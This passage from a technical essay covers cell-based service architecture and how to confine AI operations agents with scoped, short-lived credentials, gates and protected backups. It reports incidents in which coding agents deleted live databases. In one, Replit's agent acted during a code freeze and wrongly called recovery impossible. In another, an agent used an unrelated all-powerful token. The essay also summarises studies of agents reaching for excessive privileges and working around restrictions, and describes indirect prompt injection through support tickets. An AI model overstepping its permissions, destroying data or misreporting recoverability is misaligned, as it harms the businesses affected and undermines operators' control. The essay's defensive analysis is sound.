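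This reduced the capacity Uber needs in normal operation from twice the peak to 1.3 times. By the time of the report, the company had removed more than a million cores and raised utilisation to about 30%, with availability at 99.97%.

Uber had more than 6,000 services, and many critical ones stopped working if an unimportant one didn't answer. Bansal and colleagues report that engineers had to make more than 4,000 such dependencies safe to achieve the saving. Uber applied the method only to programs that store no data.

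Uber's regions back each other up, so they are not strictly cells, but an operator can use a cell's reserve capacity for other work in the same way. The invoicing service could generate annual reports on each cell's spare servers and stop whenever customers need the capacity. This is useful only if the operator has enough work that can wait.

### What it takes to build and run cells

Moving to cells may cost more in engineering time than in servers. *Slack's Migration to a Cellular Architecture* describes how the workplace chat company took a year and a half to move its most critical services to cells. Each cell is one availability zone, and engineers can "drain" a zone by sending its traffic elsewhere. They wanted to be able to drain a zone within five minutes because Slack promises 99.99% availability, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year.

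The work was slow because Slack's services were written in four programming languages and found one another in several ways. Adding a drain switch to every service would have meant writing it several times. Instead, the engineers kept each request inside the zone where it arrived, so only the edge load balancers had to redirect traffic.

Stored data was harder. In the Tern Stories interview *We Should Be Able to Drain an AZ*, project leader Cooper Bethea explains that Slack's main database consisted of thousands of groups of copies, each with one primary copy that accepted changes. To drain a zone, the database team had to write software that could quickly and reliably move every primary role in that zone to a copy elsewhere. The cache kept most items on a single server, so engineers had to add copies in each zone and work out which parts of the code could tolerate slightly outdated data.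 Some of this work was likely to continue for up to a year after the main project.

Cells also required Slack's teams to continually monitor their capacity in every zone instead of only the total. Draining one of three zones removes a third of the capacity, so each zone can be at most two-thirds busy beforehand. Slack practised by draining a zone every week. Draining probably protected Slack better against broken equipment and mistaken settings than against poison requests, since its load balancers divide traffic by zone, not by customer.

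DoorDash, a food-delivery company, runs one copy of each service in every cell and forbids traffic between cells. Services that engineers haven't yet moved, or that can exist only once, run in a shared "global cell". *Staying in the Zone* (Wong and Stepanian, 2024) attributes the company's rising bill for moving data between availability zones to the growing number of services, not to cells as such. But traffic to a single load balancer, in front of a data-collection service in the global cell, made up about 20% of the largest part of the bill.

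DoorDash moved that service into the cell where its callers ran and let them contact it directly. This reduced the bill so sharply that the cloud provider asked whether DoorDash was having an outage. The global cell had added expense, and the other cells had all depended on it. Half-finished migrations tend to leave arrangements like this in place.

Other operating costs grow with the number of cells:

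- Alarms multiply. If one copy of the service has 20 alarms and each goes off by mistake once a year, 50 copies produce about 1,000 false alarms, or nearly three a day. Engineers need software that groups and filters them.
- Releases take longer because of the bake time between waves. Several versions are often running at once, and engineers have to keep them compatible.
- Queries that span cells are slow as well as fragile. If each cell takes too long to answer 1% of requests, a query that needs all 50 cells takes too long 39% of the time.
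- Engineers have to maintain a special arrangement for every customer who has outgrown a cell.
- The tools for moving customers need regular testing, even if the operator seldom uses them.

Data that covers several customers is particularly hard to handle. Engineers at Salesforce give the example of a table of statistics on many customers and ask whether to recalculate it each time one of them moves. Such a table also doesn't belong in any one cell, so the operator has to collect the figures outside the cells.

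AWS's guide lists "less idle resources" as an advantage of small cells, but this contradicts the arithmetic of pooling. In later slides, AWS (2025) lists better cost efficiency as an advantage of large cells and describes small ones as complex to operate at scale.

### Do cells reduce the total amount of failure?

Dividing a service into cells doesn't automatically reduce the average amount of service customers lose. If every cell fails as often as the undivided service did, n cells have n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact, as AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* acknowledges.

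Suppose the invoicing service has two outages a year, each lasting two hours, so every customer loses four hours. If the operator divides it into 50 cells and each cell still has two such outages, there are 100 outages a year, or about two a week. Each outage affects only 2% of customers, but every customer still loses four hours a year, so availability stays at 99.95%.

AWS expects cells to do better than this because they are easier to test and quicker to repair. If each cell had a quarter fewer outages and each outage lasted half as long, each customer would lose 1.5 hours a year instead of four. AWS publishes no figures for either effect, and recovery isn't always quick. In July 2024, the failure of a single Kinesis cell lasted nearly seven hours.

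The assumption that each cell fails as often as the whole service did is also wrong for many faults. The table compares an undivided service with the same service split into 50 cells, for causes that produce one outage a year in the undivided service.

| Cause | Outages a year in 50 cells | Customers harmed each time | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's poison request | 1 | 2% | 1/50 |
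| A bad release that engineers stop after one cell | 1 | 2% | 1/50 |
| A database that fails once a year wherever it is installed | 50 | 2% | Unchanged |
| A fault in something that every cell shares | 1 | 100% | Unchanged |

Poison requests come from customers, and dividing a service into cells doesn't add customers. Each cell has a fiftieth of the customers, so it receives a fiftieth of the poison requests. For these faults, cells greatly improve the average even if recovery is no faster.

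Dividing servers into small cells can increase the average harm when a server breaks. In the example with 30 servers, one broken server harmed nobody when all the servers formed a single pool, but it overloaded a cell of three. An operator who creates small cells without adding servers may replace rare large outages with frequent small ones that the undivided service would have avoided.

### Why a small outage can be better at the same average

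Small outages have several advantages over total ones, even when average downtime is the same. If 2% of shops can't take cards, shoppers can often go to another shop, but if no shop can, trade stops. A total outage also overwhelms support staff and creates a backlog for every machine at once, which can prolong recovery. When only one cell fails, engineers can compare it with the 49 healthy ones.

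But frequent outages take up more of engineers' time, which is why Facebook preferred rare, larger data losses. A simple model can weigh the two against each other. Let F be the cost of handling an outage of any size, and H the harm from a total outage. Suppose harm grows with the square of the share of customers affected, so that an outage affecting half of them does a quarter of the harm. One total outage costs F + H. The c small outages that replace it cost:

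c × (F + H / c²) = cF + H / c

This is less than F + H when H is greater than cF. If handling an outage costs $5,000 in staff time, 50 cells are worthwhile on these grounds only if a total outage does more than $250,000 of harm. With ten cells, the threshold is $50,000. These thresholds assume that harm grows with the square of the number of customers affected. If it grows only in proportion to that number, small outages at the same average are never cheaper.

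An individual customer gains nothing from this, since it loses the same four hours a year. The operator benefits, as does anyone who depends on many customers at once, such as a bank regulator or a hospital network.

### Services that should not use cells

AWS recommends cells for services where any downtime does great damage, financial systems that a country's economy depends on, extremely large systems, and services where some customers need their own copy. It also recommends them for services that must be back within 30 seconds after a failure and lose less than five seconds of data. Cells contribute only indirectly to these recovery goals, which depend on standby copies that the operator could build without dividing the service into cells.

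Cells are a poor choice for several kinds of service:

- Small services. With four servers, two cells of two would have to stay below 50% of capacity to survive a broken server, compared with 75% for the undivided service.
- Services whose customers constantly interact. A marketplace that matches any buyer with any seller, or a search over everybody's messages, would need most cells for most requests.
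- Services where one customer sends most of the traffic. The cell with that customer is nearly as large as the original service.
- Services whose outages mostly come from something the cells would share, such as an outside login provider.
- Services that a team still releases and repairs by hand. Fifty copies would multiply the work and the opportunities for error.
- Services that can be down for a few hours without much harm, such as an internal reporting tool.

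An operator who is unsure can go through the last two years of outages and estimate how much cells would have reduced each one. Suppose the invoicing service was down for ten hours: three because of poison requests, two because of bad releases and five because of its login provider. Ten cells would have prevented at most 90% of the five hours caused by poison requests and bad releases, or 2.25 hours a year. If an hour of total outage costs the company $20,000, the cells would save at most $45,000 a year, not enough to pay for one engineer. At $1 million an hour, they would be an easy decision. Two years may not include the rare outage that does the most damage, so the operator should also consider what a day without service would cost.

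Cheaper measures often provide much of the protection. Limiting each customer's requests stops most floods, and even without cells, an operator can install a new version on a few servers first. Shuffle sharding may be enough for programs that store no data. If one operation, such as producing annual reports, causes most of the crashes, it can run on its own servers.

A company that wants cells can start with two. AWS suggests treating the existing service as "cell zero", putting a router in front of it and gradually moving customers to a new cell. Two cells halve the blast radius. The engineers also have to build the router, the monitoring and the migration tools, so the company learns how much work cells take before it commits to more.

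## Confining an automated agent to one cell

Many online services now receive commands from AI agents as well as from customers and engineers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited or no human approval of each step. How well cells limit the harm an agent can do depends on its role. An agent that issues invoices for a shop is a customer of the invoicing service, so the cell router confines its requests as it would any other customer's. An agent that restarts the service's servers and installs its updates is an operator, and it may hold credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, for every cell.

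### An agent that uses the service

Suppose the invoicing service has 50 equal cells, and a shop's agent misinterprets an error message and sends the same request 200 times a second. The flood stays in the shop's cell, as any other customer's flood or poison request would, so the blast radius is at most 2%. The router doesn't need to distinguish between requests written by people, ordinary programs and agents.

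Cells protect the other customers but not the shop. If the agent cancels all the shop's invoices, the service will carry out each cancellation because it is a valid request. The shop then needs a way to undo the changes.

Confinement also weakens when one agent acts for many customers. Suppose an accounting firm's agent can log in to the accounts of 50 client businesses, which hashing has spread over the 50 cells. On average, these clients occupy 50 × (1 − (49/50)^50), or about 32, of the cells. A bad request that the agent repeats for every client could harm about 64% of the service's customers. The operator can use the override table to put all the firm's clients in one cell, if they fit.

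### An agent that runs the service

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a typical operations agent. It receives tasks from people or from automatic alerts, reads logs and measurements, and changes the service through the cloud provider's tools. It may also write and run its own programs. The credentials it can access include those of the tools it calls.

An automated agent's commands don't pass through the cell router. They go to the control plane or directly to the machines, which carry them out if the agent's credential is valid. An agent on a server in cell 7 can delete the databases of all 50 cells if its credential works in all 50, while an agent running outside every cell can harm only cell 7 if its credential works only there. An agent's blast radius therefore depends on its permissions, not on where it runs. Jarmak (2026) makes the same point about what an agent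 can do in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, and adds that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove any of those abilities.

What an agent can actually do may be much more than anyone meant to allow. An engineer can find out by following the credentials:

1. List every credential that the agent receives.
2. List everything those credentials can read, including files, logs and settings, and add any other credentials found there.
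3. Add every identity the agent can create or borrow, and every program it can direct, such as the release system.
4. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

Suppose the agent's credential works only in cell 7, but the agent can read a log collector's settings, which contain a token that works in every cell. The agent's blast radius is then 100%, even though its own permissions look narrow.

Customers can also influence an operations agent. *KedgeFlow* (2026) points out that such an agent may base its plans on support tickets and logs, which can contain text from outsiders. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called indirect prompt injection. A customer in cell 7 could then send a support ticket that redirects an agent with credentials for every cell. Cell boundaries would keep the effects of that customer's poison request inside cell 7, but they wouldn't contain the agent's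 commands. Checking the agent's identity doesn't help, because the commands do come from the agent.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and that its own engineers use. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer and given it the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

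In a public reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customers had contacted the company about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

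The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon denied that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Both sides agree about the permissions, though they disagree about blame. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro used them. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Its main remedy was to require peer review for access to live systems, which would limit both people and agents.

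The outage affected one service in one region, which is the kind of result partitioning should produce. Other regions kept working, which suggests that Cost Explorer's environment in that region was separate from those elsewhere. But this doesn't show that a boundary stopped the agent, because Amazon hasn't said whether the misconfigured role was also valid in other regions. If it was, the outage may have stayed small only because the engineers had given Kiro a task in one environment. In that case, a task covering every region could have done far more harm.

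The affected region was in mainland China, where AWS gives customers separate accounts and credentials. If its engineers' roles are divided the same way, this role could have reached at most two regions, because of how AWS issues credentials and not because of where the servers are. Neither account of the incident mentions any customers in the affected region who kept the service.

### Replit, where there was nothing to separate

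Replit sells an agent that builds applications from written instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent had instructions not to change anything. Lemkin restored the data manually, although the agent's replies had described recovery as impossible.

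SaaStr identified the agent's direct access to the live database during development as the biggest problem. The application did not separate development from live use, so the deletion affected all its records. In the December outage at AWS, by contrast, the other regions kept working.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, separate from the one the published application uses. Repeating the July command in one of these sessions would delete only development data. However, an agent without access to live data may be unable to reproduce a fault that appears only with that data.

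### PocketOS, where one token crossed the boundary

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had separate environments, but an agent still deleted its live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. When it encountered credentials that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

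The agent used a token from a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to manage PocketOS's web addresses, but it worked for everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

The most recent backups were on the deleted volume, so Crane restored one that was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and incorrectly reports that all backups were lost. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the data and keeps separate offsite copies for disasters.

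Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind of token. Railway's Abdelwahab lists several, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has now added the delay to the API and to backups.

The agent acted as a customer of Railway and as an operator of PocketOS. The harm stayed in one Railway customer's account, but it disrupted the service for all of PocketOS's customers.

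Both deletions happened at small companies, but reports of more serious incidents have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a live server and wiped a finished season.

### When a person follows the agent's advice

An agent can also cause harm without using any credentials of its own. Amazon said that only one of the outages on its shopping website in early 2026 had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

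Whichever account is more accurate, the engineer's permissions determined how far the mistake could spread. An operator who gives agents credentials for one cell at a time should therefore do the same for engineers.

### What agents do with more access than they need

Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably used the narrowest ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had more privileges than the task required. The researchers made the three low-privilege tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, then counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

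Six models used a high-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. The best stayed below 10% overall, but most did worse on infrastructure tasks, which are the closest to running a service. On those, the rate was 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, but turned to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Many ordinary tools fail during an outage, so that may be when an agent is most likely to use broad permissions. Newer models may behave better.

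*FORTIS* (2026), which also tested agents in ordinary conditions without an attacker, found excessive use of privileges across model families. Other studies looked at what agents do to real systems or realistic copies of them:

- *InfraBench* (2026) reviewed logs from 515 attempts at infrastructure tasks. Among 27 flagged actions were three destructive ones, including the deletion of live data from one copy of a database that the agent was supposed to repair. The review didn't record every action it cleared, so there may have been more.
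- *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) compared agents with people on shared scientific computers. Agents used `rm -f`, a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation, 4.3 times as often. Much of this may have been harmless tidying, but each use carries some risk.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privileges reduced premature use of high-privilege tools on every model where such use was common enough to measure. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not have this effect. Combining the privilege labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better than the labels alone. Privilege labels are easy to add, but an agent can ignore them.

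Training had a larger effect in Tu and Tu's *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). They trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. Training raised the share of attempts that the model completed safely from 64.36% to 98.48%, and reduced errors in which it exceeded its authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. If 0.79% is a rate per task, an agent that performs one task a day in each of 50 cells would still exceed its authority about once every two and a half days. Tu and Tu conclude that training adds a layer of protection but doesn't replace permission gates.

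Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

### A job that visits one cell at a time

Microsoft's October 2026 guidance recommends giving an agent the smallest set of permissions that its current task requires, under the correct identity, with a record of why the system allowed or refused each action. In a cell-based service, the current task should usually mean the task in one cell. Suppose an agent has to delete old log files from all 50 cells of the invoicing service. The job could run like this:

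1. An engineer approves the exact command and the order of the cells.
2. A small program that the agent can't change, the credential issuer, creates a credential that works only in the first cell and only for 15 minutes.
3. The agent deletes the files in that cell.
4. The credential expires, and another program checks whether the cell is healthy.
5. If it is, the issuer creates a credential for the next cell. If it isn't, the job stops and an engineer gets an alert.

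All the cells depend on the issuer, and it can grant access to any of them, so it should be as simple as the cell router. If the issuer stops, agents can't start new work, but customers shouldn't notice.

**A separate identity for each cell** limits the harm from a wrong command to the cell where the agent is working. It also lets engineers see in the logs which job in which cell issued each command. The identity must differ from the engineer's own. Otherwise the agent gets all the engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported of Kiro. Putting each cell in its own cloud account makes the separation easier, because a credential for one account normally doesn't work in another.

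An agent confined to one cell can't do work that involves several, such as moving a customer or evening out the load. It can instead ask a fixed program to make these changes, and that program can enforce its own limits. The agent also can't compare a failing cell with healthy ones unless it receives a summary of their measurements. Read-only access to the other cells would still be risky, because the agent might find credentials there. Jarmak recommends checking for permissions that are too narrow as well as too broad, since an agent that can't do what its job requires will also cause errors.

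**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a lost or forgotten credential is dangerous. The token used to delete PocketOS's database was still on disk long after Crane created it for another purpose, and a 15-minute token would have expired. However, a short lifetime doesn't prevent a fast mistake while the token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Short-lived credentials also make long jobs harder. Copying a large customer's data for three hours would take 12 of them, and the job might stop halfway if the issuer failed. An agent can also lose contact just after sending a command and not know whether it took effect, which *KedgeFlow* calls a lost-response retry. If the agent sends the command again, it may rent a second set of servers. Giving each command a unique number lets the system recognise and discard the repeat, as American Express does with some payments.

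A delayed command can also arrive after its task has been reassigned. In Jarmak's design, each new assignment of a task gets a higher number, and the target refuses commands that carry an old number. The target must make this check because the old worker may never detect that it has lost its authority. The same rule could have stopped a delayed program from overwriting DynamoDB's address record in 2025.

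**Backups outside the agent's reach** limit how much data a deletion can destroy permanently. The agent's identity should have no permission to delete or overwrite them, and they should be in a different account from the live data. With hourly backups, the cell loses at most about an hour's invoices. A delay on deletions, like Railway's 48 hours, may save those invoices too, if every route to the data enforces it.

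The agent then can't free up space by removing old backups, and deleted data takes up storage until the delay ends. It also can't restore a database without an engineer's approval, because a restore overwrites live data. Waiting for that approval makes recovery slower at night.

**Limits on spending and outgoing messages** reduce the harm an agent can do outside its cell. An agent confined to one cell can still rent a thousand servers on the company's bill, or e-mail a wrong payment demand to all 22,000 businesses in the cell, and restoring a database won't recall those e-mails. Limits of $100 a day and 20 messages an hour would restrict both kinds of harm.

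The operator has to set a daily spending limit for each cell's agent and also check the total, since 50 agents with $100 each can spend $5,000 a day. One shared allowance would be simpler, but a single agent could use it up and stop all the others. The limit should count the servers an agent starts rather than rely on bills, which may arrive hours later. Blocking connections to unapproved outside addresses also makes it harder for an agent to leak customer data.

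These limits prevent some urgent work. An agent can't add much capacity during a sudden rise in traffic or notify every customer of an outage, so engineers need a quick way to raise a limit for one job. Blocking outside addresses can also stop an agent from reading documentation or downloading a repair tool.

Requiring the agent to pass a gate before it moves to the next cell limits how many cells a repeated mistake can reach. The gate prevents quick changes to the whole service, and how much this matters depends on how fast the agent works.

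### How far an agent gets before anyone notices

If an agent needs t minutes in each cell and someone stops it T minutes after it starts doing harm, the number of cells it reaches is about:

cells reached ≈ T / t

An agent that needs two minutes per cell and runs for 30 minutes before engineers notice and stop it reaches 15 of the 50 cells, or 30% of customers. With a one-hour gate after each cell, it reaches only one cell in that time. In general, an agent that needs t minutes per cell and runs for T minutes, with a gate of g minutes after each cell, reaches an estimated T / (t + g) cells, rounded up.

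The table compares the agent with an engineer who makes the same mistake by hand and needs 20 minutes per cell.

| Time until someone notices | Engineer, no gate | Agent, no gate | Agent, one-hour gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 cell | 5 cells | 1 cell |
| 30 minutes | 2 cells | 15 cells | 1 cell |
| 90 minutes | 5 cells | 45 cells | 2 cells |
| 8 hours | 24 cells | 50 cells | 8 cells |

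Working by hand has always limited how quickly engineers can spread a mistake from one cell to another. An operator who replaces them with agents removes that limit, even if the agents make no more mistakes than the engineers did.

An agent may also need less than two minutes per cell. If each cell took nine seconds, as PocketOS's deletion did, an agent could go through all 50 in seven and a half minutes. Cloudflare's alerts in December 2025 came three minutes after the harmful change, by which time such an agent would have reached 20 cells. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged deletion that averaged about 466 files a second. No engineer can react in time to a mistake at that speed, so the gate has to be closed before the agent starts.

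The estimate also assumes the agent works on one cell at a time. If it runs the two-minute job in five cells at once, it reaches all 50 within 20 minutes. The issuer therefore has to withhold the other cells' credentials rather than rely on an instruction to go slowly.

### What the gate should check

A gate that opens after an hour helps only if somebody is watching. In the table's last row, the agent damages eight cells overnight despite the gate. A gate that stays closed until a test succeeds is safer. For the invoicing service, a program could log in to test accounts in the cell, issue an invoice and compare the number of stored records with the number before the job. Some damage takes longer to show, so the gate also needs a bake time, as a software release does.

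The check should run beneath the agent, at the boundary of the system the agent acts on. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* recommends this because agents tend to work around restrictions. The check should also compare the command with the one the engineer approved. *KedgeFlow* points out that a command's details can change between approval and execution. An approval to delete a test volume in cell 3 must therefore not also work for a live volume.

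*OpenKedge* (2026) tested a gate that compares each proposed action with the current state of the service. In one simulation, an agent proposed shutting down a server it had classified as unused, and the gate rejected the proposal because other programs depended on the server. In another, the gate rejected a cut in capacity because traffic was too high. The gate blocked the unsafe actions in all the simulations, but in a real service, a gate can recognise a dependency only if the operator's records include it.

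If the operator waits an hour at a gate after each cell, a job that takes two minutes per cell needs more than 50 hours to cover 50 cells, compared with 100 minutes without gates. Using the same waves as for a software release, with 1, 3, 10 and 36 cells and an hour between waves, shortens this to 4 hours and 40 minutes. However, if a mistake shows only in the last wave and someone notices it after 30 minutes, it reaches 15 cells.

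Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. An engineer who has to approve 50 identical deletions in a row will probably give the last 40 little attention. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that divides actions by risk. Its agent can read data and edit files in the user's own work directories without asking, but needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. Similarly, the invoicing service might let its agent access temporary files in one cell freely, but require approval for any action that deletes customer data.

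*PegasusAI Studio* proposes removing the approval step for a type of action only after evidence that the agent performs it reliably without correction. After 100 runs without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a job that visits all 50 cells would go wrong in at least one of them 78% of the time. An operator needs thousands of runs without a mistake before removing the approval steps from such a job, and should restart the count when the model changes.

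## When agents in separate cells fail together

The case for giving every cell its own agent assumes that agents' faults arise separately, stay in the cell where they arise, and do harm in proportion to that cell's size. If these assumptions hold, a misbehaving agent in one of the invoicing service's 50 cells harms at most 2% of customers. Credentials that work in only one cell help keep an agent's commands there, but they don't prevent agents in different cells from failing at the same time. If all 50 agents make the same mistake on the same morning, they can harm every customer without any of them exceeding its permissions.

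### The same model in every cell

An operator will probably pick the model that works best and use it in all 50 cells. A flaw in that model is then a common cause of failure across cells, like the defect that a July update introduced to Microsoft's gateways. If one provider runs the model for every cell, an outage there also stops all the agents at once.

However, agents that share a model don't share every mistake. A language model's output is partly random, so two copies with the same task may do different things. Mistakes caused by this randomness affect one cell at a time, and cells contain them well. Other mistakes recur whenever the same situation arises.

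*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both random and shared errors in 15 small models, using questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Among copies of one model, the random deviations from the copies' average were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Averaging more copies therefore cancels the random errors but leaves the shared ones.

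Agents are most likely to make the same mistake at the same time when they get the same input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete at most eight of their requests. Groups wasted less of this capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. The difference was large for two of the models, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

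In the invoicing service, the shared input could be a misleading alarm that reaches all 50 agents in the same minute, or a change to the instructions they all read. The program that issues credentials should therefore allow each kind of risky action in only one cell at a time, even if all 50 agents request it. This works no matter how similar the agents are, but in a real emergency the other 49 cells have to wait for the first.

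### Programs that people wrote separately

Long before AI agents existed, engineers hoped that different versions of a program would fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This removes most errors if the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

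Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and some came from the same gap in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, some students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

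Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repetition with AI coding agents supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Several agent systems made this mistake, in all three languages.

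Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, largely by outvoting a few bad versions. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting couldn't prevent those 419 failures because at least two of the three versions were wrong each time.

### How often different models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models,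 even when they came from different companies.

More recent models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time with that correlation, the chance that both are wrong is 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 4.8%. So when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

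Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that no model solved. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), and all of a smaller group of 18 were wrong on five of 63 programming problems. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. But when Chen asked 79 such questions without offering a choice of answers, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Running a service is more like answering the open-ended questions, because nobody gives the agent a short list that includes the right action.

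These tests show that independent failure is a poor starting assumption. They used questions and programming problems, though, so they don't measure how often 50 agents running a service would fail together.

Models that make the same errors are also less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. An AI reviewer that decides whether an agent may continue to the next cell could likewise approve a mistake it would have made itself. A simple program that counts the stored invoices doesn't have this weakness.

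### How much a second agent adds

An operator could borrow an idea from shuffle sharding and let each customer depend on k agents inside its cell, any one of which can do the work. Suppose each agent is out of action for a share q of the time, and a share β of that time comes from causes that stop all the agents together. This β is the beta factor from reliability engineering, not the β in the formula for the mean blast radius. The chance that a customer has no working agent is about:

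βq + ((1 − β)q)^k

The term βq is the chance of a shared failure, and the rest is the chance that all k agents have failed for separate reasons. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108, for two agents and about 0.00100 for four.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | One agent | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
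| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 85% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 118 | 1 in 118 |

At a β of 10%, adding a second agent helps a lot, but a third and fourth of the same kind barely help. Halving β to 5% with only two agents gives a 1 in 1,694 chance that both fail together, which is lower than any number of agents can achieve at 10%. In the earlier example, where a tenth of faults struck all 50 cells, β was 85%, and even a second agent would help little.

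To find β, the operator has to count the times every agent failed together, because comparing agents in pairs isn't enough. Chen proves that two groups of three or more models can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all the models in a group fail together.

The formula also covers only agents that stop or refuse to work. Extra agents increase the risk of harmful actions, because any one of them can delete a customer's invoices. Suppose q is instead the chance that an agent does this in a given year, that it equals 1%, and that a tenth of it comes from causes shared by all the agents. Going from one agent to four then raises the risk from 1% to about 3.6%. An operator can reasonably let several agents answer a customer's requests, but should let only one at a time delete anything.

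### Mixing models and staggering updates

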